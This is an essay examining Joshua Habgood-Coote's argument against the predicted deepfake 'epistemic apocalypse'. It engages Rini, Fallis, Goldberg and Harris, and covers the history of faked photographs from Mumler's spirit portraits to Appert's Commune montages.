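# Joshua Habgood-Coote's historical case against the deepfake "epistemic apocalypse"

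## Why deepfakes were expected to destroy trust in recordings

A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with deep learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program picks up patterns from many examples. Typically the program models one person's face or voice from existing recordings and lays it over a recording of somebody else, so that a well-known person seems to do or say something they never did. The philosopher Regina Rini recounts in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop* (2020) that the word comes from the username of a Reddit user, "deepfakes", who gave away a tool that let anyone with a decent home computer make such videos, and that the wider public heard of them in December 2017 through an article by the technology writer Samantha Cole. The security firm Deeptrace found 15,000 deepfakes on the web in the summer of 2019, 96% of them pornographic.

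Much of the early alarm, however, was about knowledge. People feared that if anyone could fake a video of anyone, they could no longer learn from video. Joshua Habgood-Coote, then a research fellow at the University of Leeds and now listed there as a lecturer, disputes that prediction in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* (2023), though he does not claim that deepfakes do no harm. He had published *Stop talking about fake news!* in 2019, and he applies to deepfakes a complaint he had already made about "post-truth", that the phrase has no settled meaning and that people who use it imagine an earlier age of truthful institutions that never existed. He uses "deepfake" unusually widely, for any video that comes from both a recording device and a deep learning system, even if nobody means to deceive. A picture from a camera with deep-learning autofocus would count.

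Habgood-Coote argues against what he calls the Epistemic Apocalypse narrative, which consists of three claims: that deepfakes will have terrible effects on how people gain and share knowledge, that they have no historical precedent, and that their solutions are technological. He illustrates the first claim with a quotation from the journalist Franklin Foer, who warned in *The Atlantic* in 2018 that manipulated video would destroy faith in "our strongest remaining tether to the idea of common reality". He illustrates the second with Nina Schick, who wrote in her 2020 book *Deep Fakes and the Infocalypse* that manipulating media was, until recently, the work of specialists, governments and Hollywood studios. Schick expected AI to "completely transform representations of reality".

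The narrative is a composite, as Habgood-Coote more or less admits when he calls his opening sketch of it a slightly hyperbolic collage of real claims. Not everyone he cites holds all of it. Rini, whose version of the first claim he considers the clearest, is doubtful about the third. She expects detection software to start an arms race with the fakers, and she adds that even with a reliable detector, corrections would lag behind the fakes, since they seldom travel as far or convince as many people. Habgood-Coote cites the page where she makes these points as an example of faith in technological remedies, which seems unfair to her.

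### Rini's epistemic backstop

Habgood-Coote points out that Foer does not explain why video should matter more than any other source of knowledge, or how his worry differs from the general sceptical doubt that philosophers have long known how to answer. Rini's argument explains both. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, calls it the more substantial of the two main arguments that philosophers had made by then about deepfakes and knowledge.

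Rini starts from testimony, which means learning something because a particular person tells you. People have time to check only a small part of what they believe, so they constantly depend on testimony. Rini thinks this is reasonable because testimony has norms. A speaker who reports something implies that she means it and knows what she is talking about. If she repeatedly turns out not to, she gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot, and fear of that reputation gives even people who are not very honest a reason to follow these norms. Rini argues that recordings strengthen that reason. She calls them an epistemic backstop for testimony and distinguishes two ways they support it.

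The obvious case is acute correction, in which a recording shows that someone's account is false. Rini's main example is Richard Nixon, who spent months in 1974 denying any part in the Watergate cover-up while his aides repeated the denial to the public. He then had to hand over a recording from June 1972 of him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's investigation. Even his closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks. Recordings can also correct honest witnesses. After the assassination of John F. Kennedy in 1963, people in a large crowd disagreed about where the shots had come from, and Abraham Zapruder's film gave investigators independent evidence to check their accounts against.

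Rini puts more weight on what she calls passive regulation. People who talk about a public event know that somebody may have recorded it, which makes them more careful even before any recording appears. In May 2017 Donald Trump fired James Comey, the director of the FBI, and hinted on Twitter that there were tapes that might contradict Comey's version of their conversations. A month later Trump admitted that he had none. Many observers concluded that Comey was the more believable of the two. Rini explains that Comey knew about Nixon's tapes and must have spoken with the possibility of another set in mind. She limits the claim to public events, since most people do not expect to be recorded at home, but public events include most of what matters in politics.

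Rini suspects that people give false testimony a good deal less often than they did before recording became widespread, but her paper does not measure the effect. Recording plausibly does deter false testimony, and people count on this when they film an argument with a landlord.

Deepfakes therefore threaten a check on lying, even if no one falls for a fake. Rini asks readers to imagine Nixon responding to the tape by saying that his enemies had made it with VoCo. This technique, which researchers at Princeton and Adobe presented in 2017, lets a user change what a recorded speaker says by typing new words into the transcript. In 1974 the excuse would have been absurd. Rini then imagines a recording, released late in the 2020 presidential campaign, on which Trump seems to collude with Russian agents, and imagines Trump calling it a deepfake. She is no admirer of Trump and would have found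 the content believable, but she says she would have serious doubts about the tape because so many people would have had a motive to forge it.

Rini calls such an episode a backstop crisis. A recording that ought to settle a dispute appears, but the possibility that it is a deepfake keeps it from doing so. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron had already used the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a wrongdoer gains by dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Rini focuses on the effect on everyone else. The public watches experts argue for days over a blink or a lip movement, opinion splits along party lines, and people come away doubting the next recording too. After a few such crises, people no longer accept correction from recordings. Speakers then notice that being caught on tape may not discredit them, passive regulation weakens, and listeners have less reason to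 trust what strangers tell them, even about things no camera could have recorded. Rini considers this slow loss of trust the gravest danger of deepfakes, and it worries her more than people believing false videos.

Two of Rini's real cases show how much depends on whether the denial is plausible. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, of sexual harassment, and released an audio recording when he denied it. He kept denying it, saying he could not tell whether the voice was his because "I can only hear my voice through my own body." The public did not take this seriously, and he had to resign. The outcome was different in Gabon, where President Ali Bongo had suffered a stroke and had not appeared in public for months when a video of him came out in late 2018. Some opponents called it machine-made and believed that he was dead. The video was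 probably genuine rather than a deepfake, as Bongo later reappeared, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. Rini tells this story in a footnote to show that a video can have political effects without convincing people. It is also the closest example in her paper to an actual backstop crisis.

### Photographs, paintings and independence

Rini concedes that her account of these crises is speculative and somewhat vague, and she tries to support it with philosophical work on what sort of evidence photographs provide. Kendall Walton famously argued in 1984 that to look at a photograph is literally to see the thing in it, much as one sees a distant object through a telescope. Rini's example is Looty, Queen Victoria's Pekingese, whom Friedrich Wilhelm Keyl painted in 1861 and William Bambridge photographed in 1865. On Walton's view, someone who looks at the photograph today sees Looty,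 while someone who looks at the painting sees only Keyl's picture of her.

Rini's backstop argument relies on Dan Cavedon-Taylor's claim that photographs give perceptual knowledge and handmade pictures give testimonial knowledge. It does not need the stronger claim, which many philosophers find odd, that anyone can now see a dog that died some 140 years ago. A viewer of Keyl's canvas depends on Keyl's skill and honesty, just as she would if he described the dog to her. A viewer of the photograph, it seems, depends on neither, and may even learn something the photographer never noticed, such as who was standing in the background. *Deepfakes*, Cavedon-Taylor's survey of the philosophical literature, quotes a test from Richard Moran that illustrates the difference. If we discover that a photographer does not offer his picture of a park as a true record of what happened there, the picture is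 still as good evidence as it was before. But if we discover that a speaker was not asserting what we took him to assert, his words no longer give us the reason for belief that we thought we had.

In a Berlin museum, Rini saw Leo von Klenze's 1857 painting of the Temple of Concordia at Agrigento. She had visited the temple and felt that something in the painting was wrong. A photograph confirmed that the view does not exist. Klenze had moved the temple to improve the composition. Rini trusted the photograph over the painting without hesitation, and she thinks that audio and video have the same authority.

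The argument depends on this contrast because a backstop must be independent of the testimony it checks. When two people contradict each other, a third person's word may help, but it is open to the same suspicions as theirs. A recording can settle the dispute only if its authority has a different source. Rini fears that repeated crises will take that authority away and make recordings "no more authoritative than paintings", worth only as much as the reputation of whoever produced them. Viewers would have to ask who made a video and whether to trust that person, which would make the video one more piece of testimony rather than an independent check on it.

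Habgood-Coote questions the need for an outside check on testimony only in a footnote, though the point deserves more space. People may already keep testimony honest by comparing sources, so that no single kind of evidence has to support the rest. A detective with six witnesses and no film, for example, can still compare their accounts. If people do rely on such comparisons, video becoming one more kind of testimony would not be a great disaster.

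Part of Rini's paper can serve as a reply. She grants that people had workable norms of testimony before recording existed, and she considers whether it might be healthy to rely less on recordings. But she argues that the change itself would do harm. Nobody now alive in a rich country grew up without recordings, so nobody there has practice in judging public events without them, and people may swing between believing too much and believing nothing. She also doubts that nineteenth-century habits would suit a world of instant global communication. This seems right as far as it goes, but it makes the prediction less dramatic, since a difficult period of adjustment is less serious than a permanent loss of knowledge.

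### Fallis and the information in a video

Don Fallis, a philosopher at Northeastern University, also thinks that deepfakes seriously threaten knowledge, but he gets there without any contrast between perception and testimony. Fallis, in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020), uses an account of information from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. A signal R carries the information that S is true when R is more probable if S is true than if S is false:

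P(R|S) > P(R|not S)

A signal carries more information in this sense the further the first probability exceeds the second. Fallis compares genuine videos to coral snakes, whose red, yellow and black stripes indicate venom. Some harmless king snakes have similar stripes. If these king snakes become more common, the stripes become a worse guide to venom, even though coral snakes are as dangerous as before. Similarly, genuine videos carry less information when fakes become more common, even though the videos themselves haven't changed.

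An illustration with invented numbers shows the size of the effect. Let S be the claim that a certain politician took a bribe, and R the appearance of a video that seems to show it. Suppose that such a video would appear with probability 0.5 if the bribe took place and 0.005 if it did not. The ratio of the two is 100. By Bayes' theorem, a viewer should multiply her prior odds by this ratio:

P(S|R) / P(not S|R) = [P(R|S) / P(R|not S)] × [P(S) / P(not S)]

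If she began by giving the bribe a 10% chance, her odds were 1 to 9. The video raises them to 100 to 9, a probability of about 92%. If fakes become easy to make and the chance of seeing such a video when there was no bribe rises from 0.005 to 0.05, the ratio drops from 100 to 10. The same video then raises her odds to only 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

The damage depends on how likely the viewer thought the event was before she saw the video. If she had thought the bribe as likely as not, the extra fakes would have lowered her confidence only from about 99% to 91%. Fakes do the most harm to videos of things that people would otherwise find hard to believe, including most of the recordings that bring down presidents. A viewer who merely thinks fakes are common will put 0.05 into the formula and end up just as unsure, even if fakes are actually rare, which is close to what Rini fears.

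Fallis argues that deepfakes can deprive people of true beliefs as well as give them false ones. Viewers may refuse to believe a genuine video, or may believe it with less justification than they would once have had. In Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019), he said that if deepfakes became cheap and easy, videos would be "no more evidential, no more probative, than a drawing". Paloma Atencia-Linares and Marc Artiga have since used his snake analogy to argue against him. As Cavedon-Taylor summarises their 2022 paper, a mimic benefits from its colours only while predators still heed them, so mimicry stops working if it becomes too common. People would likewise come to ignore videos if deepfakes were everywhere. Deepfakes would then be useless to deceivers, but genuine videos would be ignored too.

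Habgood-Coote considers Fallis's argument much less threatening than Rini's. He argues that Fallis describes a change of degree, and that people don't lose touch with a common reality just because a source becomes somewhat less informative. Only Rini describes a change of kind, from something like seeing for oneself to taking somebody's word, so he sets out to answer her argument. The distinction is fair, but a change of degree can be large. In the bribery example, a change of degree alone turned a near-certainty into roughly even odds.

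## Habgood-Coote's view that trust in recordings rests on social norms

In Rini's argument, viewers of a video can rely either on themselves alone, as when they watch something happen, or on one other person, as when a friend describes it to them. Habgood-Coote replies that much of what people know depends instead on a whole group of people who follow shared norms. If knowledge from recordings has always depended on such a group, viewers never had the independence that deepfakes are supposed to take away.

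### Relying on a practice

Dominic Lopes, a philosopher of art, made this argument about photographs in *Four Arts of Photography* (2016). By then digital photographs were easy to alter and people had worried about this for years, yet no catastrophe had followed. Newsrooms and forensic laboratories had largely stopped using film, so film could not explain why photographers stayed honest. Lopes's explanation is that where people use photography to find things out, manipulation "is unprofessional, and is punished".

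Editors do punish manipulation. Narciso Contreras lost his job with the Associated Press for removing a camera from a picture, part of which Bush shows in *Writing on photography*. In 2009 the *New York Times* learned that Edgar Martins had digitally altered many of the architectural photographs in a portfolio just published in its magazine. The online slideshow disappeared, and the paper later sent all its freelance photographers a reminder of its policy on manipulation, as Photocritic International (2009) reported. The editors could enforce the policy afterwards, even though it had not kept the pictures out of the magazine.

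Lopes needs these norms because his definition of a photograph is very broad. An image counts if its maker started from information that a camera or similar device recorded from light, no matter what the maker did with it afterward. Gerhard Richter traced *Betty* from a projected slide and finished it in paint, and Lopes considers it literally a photograph. Catharine Abell, in her part of Abell, Atencia-Linares and colleagues' *The New Theory of Photography* (2018), objects that such a permissive theory cannot explain why photographs are good evidence unless it restricts what may happen after the exposure. Lopes can answer that the restrictions belong to particular practices, such as news photography, whose members agree not to alter the recorded scene.

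With that answer, Habgood-Coote concedes more to Rini than he acknowledges. She was impressed that photographs are mechanical records, which do not vary with what the photographer believes. The norms of news photography protect that mechanism rather than replace it, and they give viewers a reason to think that nobody has interfered with it.

Habgood-Coote takes his general account from Sanford Goldberg, a philosopher at Northwestern University who studies how people depend on one another for knowledge. In *Epistemically engineered environments* (2017), Goldberg argues that people depend on others when they read an instrument, as well as when someone tells them something. Somebody designed the thermometer to track the temperature, somebody built it and somebody may have to maintain it, and its users are entitled to expect all of them to do this properly. Goldberg had earlier leaned towards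 the view that someone reading a thermometer relies on no one, because a thermometer can take neither blame nor credit. A friend who reports the temperature, by contrast, can be held responsible if he gets it wrong and deserves some of the credit if he gets it right.

Habgood-Coote calls this diffuse reliance because it is spread over a social practice rather than placed on one identifiable person. Goldberg's example is the thought "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". Someone who has not heard that the prime minister has died may reasonably conclude that the prime minister is alive, though nobody has told her so. She relies on newspapers, broadcasters and gossip to bring her such news quickly. She could not draw the same conclusion after a week on a mountain without a phone.

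Goldberg applies the idea to Bertrand Russell's stopped clock, a stock example in the theory of knowledge in which someone looks at a stopped clock and by luck reads the right time. Philosophers usually say that her belief is true and justified but too lucky to count as knowledge. Goldberg thinks the verdict depends on whether there is a practice of looking after clocks. If she was entitled to expect someone to wind this one and nobody did, her belief may not even be justified. Applied to recordings, this means that misconduct by people a viewer has never heard of can undermine her justification for believing what she sees, even when it is true.

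According to Habgood-Coote, viewers of a recording rely on the people who operate the camera and microphone, process the results and pass them on. Someone who makes an inaccurate deepfake and presents it as real breaks the norms of this practice, as people did before deepfakes when they cut interviews misleadingly, changed the speed of a film or attached old footage to a new event. Deepfakes therefore make an already imperfect practice less reliable, but they don't change the kind of knowledge it gives. In *Deepfakes and the History of Faked Photography* (2023), a Cardiff University blog post published shortly before the paper, he calls this "bad news" but not a reason for general scepticism.

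### How much cheating a practice can survive

This is a good answer to Rini's claim about a change of kind, but a change of degree can also be large, as the bribery example showed. In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Fallis considers only changes of degree and still calls deepfakes a "serious threat to knowledge". If one in three thermometers of a certain make is faulty, the owner of one can no longer learn the temperature from it, even though she depends on the manufacturer in the same way she would if nearly all of them worked.

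Habgood-Coote admits that Goldberg doesn't account for practices whose members only partly follow the norms. This is a serious gap, since photography has always been such a practice. Goldberg says that beliefs based on an instrument are justified if the people behind it meet the appropriate norms and unjustified if they do not. Habgood-Coote suggests that viewers keep some important justification as long as the violations are "non-catastrophic". That seems reasonable, but he doesn't say which violations are catastrophic, and his opponents think that deepfakes are. Goldberg also says in a note that people familiar with social practices can infer that the members of a legitimate, ongoing one very probably follow its norms. This makes the difficulty worse, because viewers who keep hearing of fakes would lose that reassurance.

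An opponent could therefore accept everything Habgood-Coote says about diffuse reliance and still predict disaster, so the philosophical argument cannot settle the matter alone. Habgood-Coote anticipates this objection and replies that faking was historically so widespread that anyone who calls deepfakes a catastrophic violation of social norms must also stop trusting past recordings.

Much also depends on which practice a video comes from. Lopes was writing about professionals, who have employers and reputations to lose. In *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (2022), Rini and Cohen point out that deepfakes take far less knowledge, money and time than other kinds of video manipulation, and that people can make them as anonymously as the internet allows. Editors can't punish anonymous uploaders by firing them. Atencia-Linares and Artiga, whose paper Cavedon-Taylor summarises, treat punishment as only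 one of the things that keep photographs reliable. Another is the resources needed to make fakes, which deepfake software reduces even if everyone's norms stay the same. They nevertheless expect the system to tolerate deepfakes, perhaps even in large numbers.

Oliver Laas rejects the idea that relying on a machine is really relying on people. According to Cavedon-Taylor's summary, Laas thinks that someone who presses a button without reflection trusts the machine and not its designers, and he cites the anger people feel at machines that fail. That seems weak evidence, since people who get angry at a broken kettle may also hold the shop or the manufacturer responsible. Goldberg is also explaining what makes a belief justified, which need not match what users feel.

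### Trusting the source of a video

Two years before Habgood-Coote's paper, Keith Raymond Harris's *Video on demand* (2021) had also argued that fears of an epistemic catastrophe were overblown, because a video's power as evidence depends on its source as well as its content. A realistic video from a dubious source may convince nobody, while a poor one from a trusted source may be compelling. As Cavedon-Taylor explains, Harris grants that deepfakes may threaten the value of footage by itself, but he expects footage from suitable broadcasters, newspapers and social media accounts to lose little. These sources have to be more careful about what they show and may have to use less material from outside. Harris acknowledges that trusted channels are not perfectly secure. In July 2020 hackers used the Twitter accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and more than a hundred others to promote a bitcoin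 scam. But he points out that getting a fake into such a channel is harder than making one, and that better security can make it harder still.

Habgood-Coote remarks in a footnote that, from Rini's standpoint, an answer like this effectively concedes her point. If people believe a video because a broadcaster vouches for it, they are taking the broadcaster's word, which is what she said would happen. Harris comes close to admitting this in *Video on demand*, writing that video has arguably given perceptual knowledge, that deepfakes will arguably make it less able to, and that some footage may continue to give testimonial knowledge.

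Harris takes a firmer line in his later paper, *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, where he calls it an oversimplification to say that watching a video used to be like witnessing the event. People could always alter footage or misdescribe it, so viewers always had to consider where it came from. This brings him much closer to Habgood-Coote, though Harris thinks viewers rely on particular sources, while Habgood-Coote thinks they rely on a whole practice. The two accounts are compatible enough, since a newspaper's pictures deserve trust partly because its photographers and editors follow the norms. But Harris also warns that people may distrust good sources or trust bad ones. For example, some viewers rejected the Moon landing footage despite the broadcasters behind it.

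Rini wants a backstop that does not depend on anyone's word. It might be enough to meet a weaker condition, that the people behind the recording have no part in the dispute, just as the engineers who designed Nixon's tape recorders had no stake in Watergate. A clip that a rival campaign leaks just before an election fails even this condition, which is partly why Rini's imagined Trump tape is such a hard case.

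Habgood-Coote suggests that people already check sources of testimony against one another, in what he calls a coherentist system. If so, testimony may need no backstop. He illustrated this in a Marketplace interview, *Should we worry about deepfakes and an “epistemic apocalypse”?* (2023). AI-made pictures of Pope Francis in a designer coat fooled many people, including the interviewer, but it mattered very little whether they were real. When fake pictures of Donald Trump's arrest appeared, people could check what other sources said Trump had been doing that day.

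Such comparisons only help if the sources are independent. Harris points out that generative AI could produce any number of consistent videos of an event that never happened. Ten clips from one forger are no better evidence than one clip. Cross-checking therefore cannot replace knowledge of sources, because a viewer who does not know where the clips came from cannot tell that they should count as one.

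### Technochauvinism

Habgood-Coote's other main complaint is about the remedies people propose. The word he uses in the paper is "technochauvinism", which he takes from Meredith Broussard's book *Artificial Unintelligence* (2018). He means an attitude made up of three tendencies:

- techno-solutionism, which is repackaging social problems as technological ones;
- techno-optimism, which is believing that technological systems can perform complex tasks;
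- techno-fixation, which is ignoring or playing down the people who design, operate and maintain these systems.

He finds all three in talk about self-driving cars. Enthusiasts offered the cars as a cure for traffic problems and had been promising them for about ten years when he wrote. They rarely mentioned the badly treated workers who prepare the data used to train the cars to recognise images. He objects to the tendencies because they give people false beliefs about politics, about what machines can do and about the people involved, not because he thinks they are bad in themselves.

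Habgood-Coote made a related charge in the Marketplace interview, better described as one of "technological determinism", the view that technology drives social change largely by itself. He complained that when people see others believing false things, they assume that "the technology has got to be the cause". He would start with the political reasons for a long decline of trust in the media and other authorities, and with the economics of news. In his view, social media did more damage by taking income from local and national news organisations than by changing how people engage with reality.

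One of the two charges can apply without the other, as it does with Rini. She has little faith in detection software, so she is not a techno-solutionist, but in her account deepfakes set off the loss of trust. Habgood-Coote told Marketplace that warnings about deepfakes are more likely to cause it. He said that one deepfake does not make someone doubt every video, but a persuasive book about the coming apocalypse might. He offered no evidence for this. His mechanism is almost the same as Rini's, since in both accounts people stop believing genuine videos because they think fakes are common.

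The clearest sign of techno-solutionism in the debate about deepfakes is the hope for better detection software. Habgood-Coote accepts that someone may develop an effective detector, but he doubts that it would solve the underlying problem. He also doubts that it would outperform skilled people, since comparisons at the time had tested software against untrained viewers. He worries most that the search for a detector distracts from the reasons people distrust the media and politicians, which he thinks are often good. He sees techno-fixation in the idea that anyone can make a convincing deepfake by pressing a button, since the best examples at the time, the Tom Cruise videos, also needed a gifted impersonator.

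Habgood-Coote is almost as critical of plans that only defend established media. Schick's programme includes raising awareness, supporting credible journalism and fact-checkers, building tools to detect fakes and authenticate reliable information, and setting up institutions against political misinformation. Habgood-Coote does not object to these measures in themselves, but he notes that Schick describes both the support for journalism and the technical tools as defence. He thinks she protects established journalism without asking what is wrong with it. He connects this with the "post-truth" story he criticised earlier, which describes a decline from a better age and so makes defending old institutions look like the obvious cure.

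This criticism is in tension with the rest of his argument. The norm against manipulation that he admires works because news organisations can afford to employ photographers and are willing to dismiss those who break it. In the paper he lists a focus on newspaper funding among the signs of political conservatism, but in the interview he blamed the loss of that funding for weakening media that had "some degree of reliability". He could consistently want newspapers to be both better funded and thoroughly reformed, but money for journalism still looks like one of the social remedies he is asking for.

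### His remedies and the people he wants to protect

Habgood-Coote claims that people know much more about designing better social practices than about neutralising dangerous technology, though he does little to support this. He first proposes making "deepfake" a term of reproach, as photojournalists did with "fake", so that the word brings to mind dishonest faking more than deep learning. His own very wide definition of the word would not help with this. As an example of ordinary people enforcing a norm online, he cites Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett, who in 2014 started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts that falsely claimed to belong to Black people. Their campaign partly answers the problem of anonymity, because users could call out a false account without knowing who ran it.

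He also proposes removing the financial incentives for making deepfake pornography, banning deepfake forums from mainstream sites and taking down open-source tools. He thinks these steps might reduce the number of realistic deepfakes more cheaply than investing in detection, partly because they would make the necessary skills harder to learn. He concedes that hoping to uninvent deepfakes this way may be a little optimistic.

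Closing forums may move people elsewhere. European Science-Media Hub's *Fighting abusive deepfakes* (2021) describes research which found that deepfake projects had moved from moderated sites to unmoderated ones such as GitHub, where programmers share code, and had kept their ties to Reddit. This could be a reason to target the tools on GitHub too, but people who had already copied the code would still have it. Taking away the money does not require finding every copy, so it looks more promising, at least against people who make deepfakes for profit.

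Habgood-Coote expects the most serious harms to fall on women and racialised minorities. A politician who appears in a deepfake can produce evidence of what she really said. Pornographic deepfakes do harm without deceiving viewers, most of whom know that the famous actress never made the film. He argues that the videos present women's faces and bodies as interchangeable and so spread sexist propaganda. He fears that white supremacists will use deepfakes in a similar way. In his view, virtual influencers such as Shudu, a computer-generated Black model on Instagram, already show how such software can turn racialised people into commodities.

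Harris adds a psychological explanation of how a video can harm a woman without convincing anyone. Viewers can come to associate her with a sexual act even if they know she never performed it, and the association may damage her career. Rini does not dispute who the usual victims are, and told New Philosopher that "in numerical terms, the big concern" is pornography. Habgood-Coote had much better evidence about women than about racialised minorities. Deeptrace had already found that nearly all deepfakes were pornographic, while his fears about racist propaganda were mostly a prediction.

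The norm Habgood-Coote borrows from photojournalism would not prevent most of the harm done by pornographic deepfakes. It forbids passing off an altered picture as a true record, so someone who posts a deepfake labelled "fake" has not broken it. The wrong is using a woman's face without her consent. A norm against that would also have to cover deepfakes that are honestly labelled or kept private, and he does not develop one.

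## What the history of faked photographs and films shows

Habgood-Coote's reply to people who expect a catastrophe depends on how common faking used to be. His main source on the early period is Mia Fineman, a photography curator at the Metropolitan Museum of Art. In *Faking It*, Fineman (2012) argues that the old saying "the camera does not lie" is a fiction, and she traces the use of techniques such as multiple exposure, montage and retouching in politics, journalism, advertising and art.

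Much of this manipulation made up for the limits of early cameras. Habgood-Coote explains that photographers added clouds from a second negative because an exposure that brought out the land usually left the sky blank. They often used the same clouds in several pictures. Portrait studios employed artists to colour prints and make the sitters look better. By the 1850s retouched photographs were hanging in exhibitions, and photographic societies in London and Paris tried to keep them out.

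Retouching of this kind hardly affects Rini's argument. A seascape with borrowed clouds misleads people about the weather, but it is still good evidence of the coastline. But other composites invented events. In 1857 George Washington Wilson cut figures out of separate portraits, arranged them as a crowd and photographed the result. According to Smithsonian magazine's *What the History of ‘Spirit Photography’ Portends for the Future of Deepfake*, his gallerist received many enquiries about when and where these people had met.

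### Mumler's ghosts

William Mumler, a Boston engraver, took a self-portrait in 1861 and found a second figure on it when he developed it. As the Photographic Resource Center's *Spiritualism and Spirit Photography* recounts, he later moved to New York, where he charged as much as $10 for a spirit portrait. The ghosts were probably double exposures, with the "spirit" partly exposed to look transparent, but sceptics who went into the darkroom with him could not work out how he did it. In 1869 the city marshal charged him with fraud. The showman P. T. Barnum testified against him and showed the court a fake spirit photograph of himself. The judge let Mumler go because the prosecution had not proved any trickery, but the case hurt his reputation so badly that he destroyed most of his negatives.

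On 4 May 1869 a columnist in the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" The writer imagined a faked picture of the preacher Henry Ward Beecher in a woman's arms, and worried about what such fakes would do to private reputations and to future historians. These worries resemble those in articles about deepfakes from 2018.

It is hard to tell how many people Mumler fooled. Habgood-Coote writes that the pictures seem to have convinced a significant portion of the public. Peter Manseau, a Smithsonian curator who wrote a book about the trial, is less sure. He thinks many people took the pictures seriously but not literally, because they found comfort in them. Andie Tucher, a historian of journalism at Columbia University, takes a similar view in *I believe in faking* (2017), describing sitters who chose to trust their imaginations and emotions over the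 expert witnesses.

Manseau also says that people at the time had no understanding that an image should be objective. If he is right, Mumler had little trust to destroy. But the *World*'s columnist wrote that people had treasured photographs, believing they could not lie, so some people must have expected them to be objective. A later episode supports Habgood-Coote's case better, although he does not mention it. In the early 1920s Arthur Conan Doyle published photographs of fairies that two girls had faked in Cottingley, England, and in 1922 a headline writer asked whether he was "Hopelessly Crazy". One headline is weak evidence, but it suggests that people could learn to laugh at one suspicious kind of photograph without losing trust in the rest.

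### Appert's montages of the Paris Commune

In the spring of 1871, revolutionaries ran Paris as an independent commune until the French government, then based at Versailles, retook the city with great bloodshed. Soon afterwards, the portrait studio of Eugène Appert issued *Crimes de la Commune*, a series of nine pictures showing the rebels killing hostages and other prisoners. Two brothers used the name Eugène Appert for their business, and the younger, Ernest-Charles, probably made the series.

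*Eugène Appert, who photoshopped the Paris Commune* (Clifford, 2025) describes how Appert made his montages. He paid for a licence to photograph captured Communards in prison, pinned a plain sheet to the wall of the yard and offered the prisoners as many copies as they liked, without telling them what else he wanted the portraits for. He then photographed the places where the killings had happened and, in his studio, costumed actors playing the killers and the victims. He cut out the actors, stuck them onto the views, pasted the prisoners' heads onto their bodies, and painted in smoke, blood and shadows. The method clearly resembles face-swapping, and Habgood-Coote treats the series as a forerunner of political deepfakes. The montage of the women's prison at Versailles has a flaw, with the same dress appearing twice in the front row.

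Appert's montages showed real killings but changed the details. An angry crowd had shot the generals Lecomte and Thomas one after the other, but in his montage an orderly firing squad shoots them together, as if the Commune had decreed it. He also put the Communard leader Théophile Ferré at an execution that Ferré had ordered but did not attend. The International Institute of Social History says Appert had no sympathy for the Communards and meant his montages to discredit them. But his motives may have been mainly commercial. Stéphanie Sotteau Soualle's thesis, *Appert, photographe parisien (1860-1890)*, portrays him as an opportunist who photographed the political elite without taking sides.

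The pictures sold in their thousands until the government banned them in December 1871, citing the need to keep the public peace. The Met's *Recreations of the Fall of the Paris Commune* takes the ban as evidence that they were powerful propaganda. That may be so, but a picture can inflame people who know that someone composed it, so the ban doesn't show that viewers were deceived.

Habgood-Coote gives two accounts of whether the French public believed Appert's montages. In a Cardiff University blog post of January 2023, he writes that they "seem to have convinced a large portion of the French public". In the paper, published two months later, he says it is unclear whether people took them for genuine, though a public that knew nothing about photographic tricks probably took them seriously. The paper's more cautious account is better founded, because historians disagree even about whether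 Appert was trying to deceive anyone. Laurent Bihl thinks he passed the montages off as real photographs. Bertrand Tillier thinks he did not try to hide that they were composites, and Christine Lapostolle suggests he was trying to show events more faithfully than the slow cameras of the time could.

Later viewers were easier to mislead, so the *World*'s columnist seems to have been right to worry about future historians. Around the Commune's centenary, publishers in West Germany and France reprinted the pictures without saying they were montages, and the newspaper *Ouest-France* did the same in 2016.

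### Newspapers, war films and film stock

In the blog post, Habgood-Coote writes that American illustrated newspapers of the 1880s and 1890s are perhaps "our best historical model" for the world people fear deepfakes will create. Until the 1880s newspapers could not print photographs, so engravers copied them by hand and often embellished them. Halftone printing, which reproduces a photograph as a pattern of dots, made the copying unnecessary, but printers kept retouching the pictures. In 1884 the engraver Stephen Horgan wrote that all photographs were "altered to a greater or lesser degree" before they appeared in a newspaper.

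Tucher gives good reasons to doubt that this is the best model. She writes that photographs remained "nearly invisible" in mass-circulation newspapers throughout those two decades, because many readers and editors found engravings livelier and easier to read than murky halftones. Readers are therefore unlikely to have lost trust in newspaper photographs, which they were not yet used to seeing. They were also used to finding jokes, hoaxes and tall tales among the news, and did not expect everything in a newspaper to be literally true.

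In his discussion of newspaper pictures, Habgood-Coote also quotes an editor who wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'", and a photographer who told a professional meeting in 1902 that he believed in faking. In Tucher's article, both remarks belong to a debate among commercial and artistic photographers, most of whom used "faking" to mean retouching, and only Horgan was writing about the press.

Habgood-Coote gives one example of faked news film, from the Spanish-American War of 1898. Drawing on Tucher's 2022 book *Not Exactly Lying*, he reports that film-makers staged cavalry charges and used toy boats to represent naval battles. This is the closest precedent for faked video, but he gives it one sentence and does not say whether audiences believed the films. His other example of early film is an entertainment from 1900 in which Georges Méliès used multiple exposures to play seven musicians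 at once.

The *New York Evening Graphic*, a tabloid of the 1920s and early 1930s, made pictures it called composographs to illustrate scandals that no photographer had witnessed. Its staff posed actors against staged backgrounds and added faces from stock photographs of the people involved. One from January 1927 illustrates the marital troubles of "Peaches" and "Daddy" Browning. The pictures were often sexual, and readers nicknamed the paper the "Porno-Graphic". Habgood-Coote sees them as a precedent for deepfake pornography, and the comparison is convincing as far as the treatment of women goes. They are less useful for judging whether fakes reduce trust in the news, because he also says that the *Graphic* was not a reliable news source. If its readers knew that, its fakes gave them little reason to trust other newspapers less.

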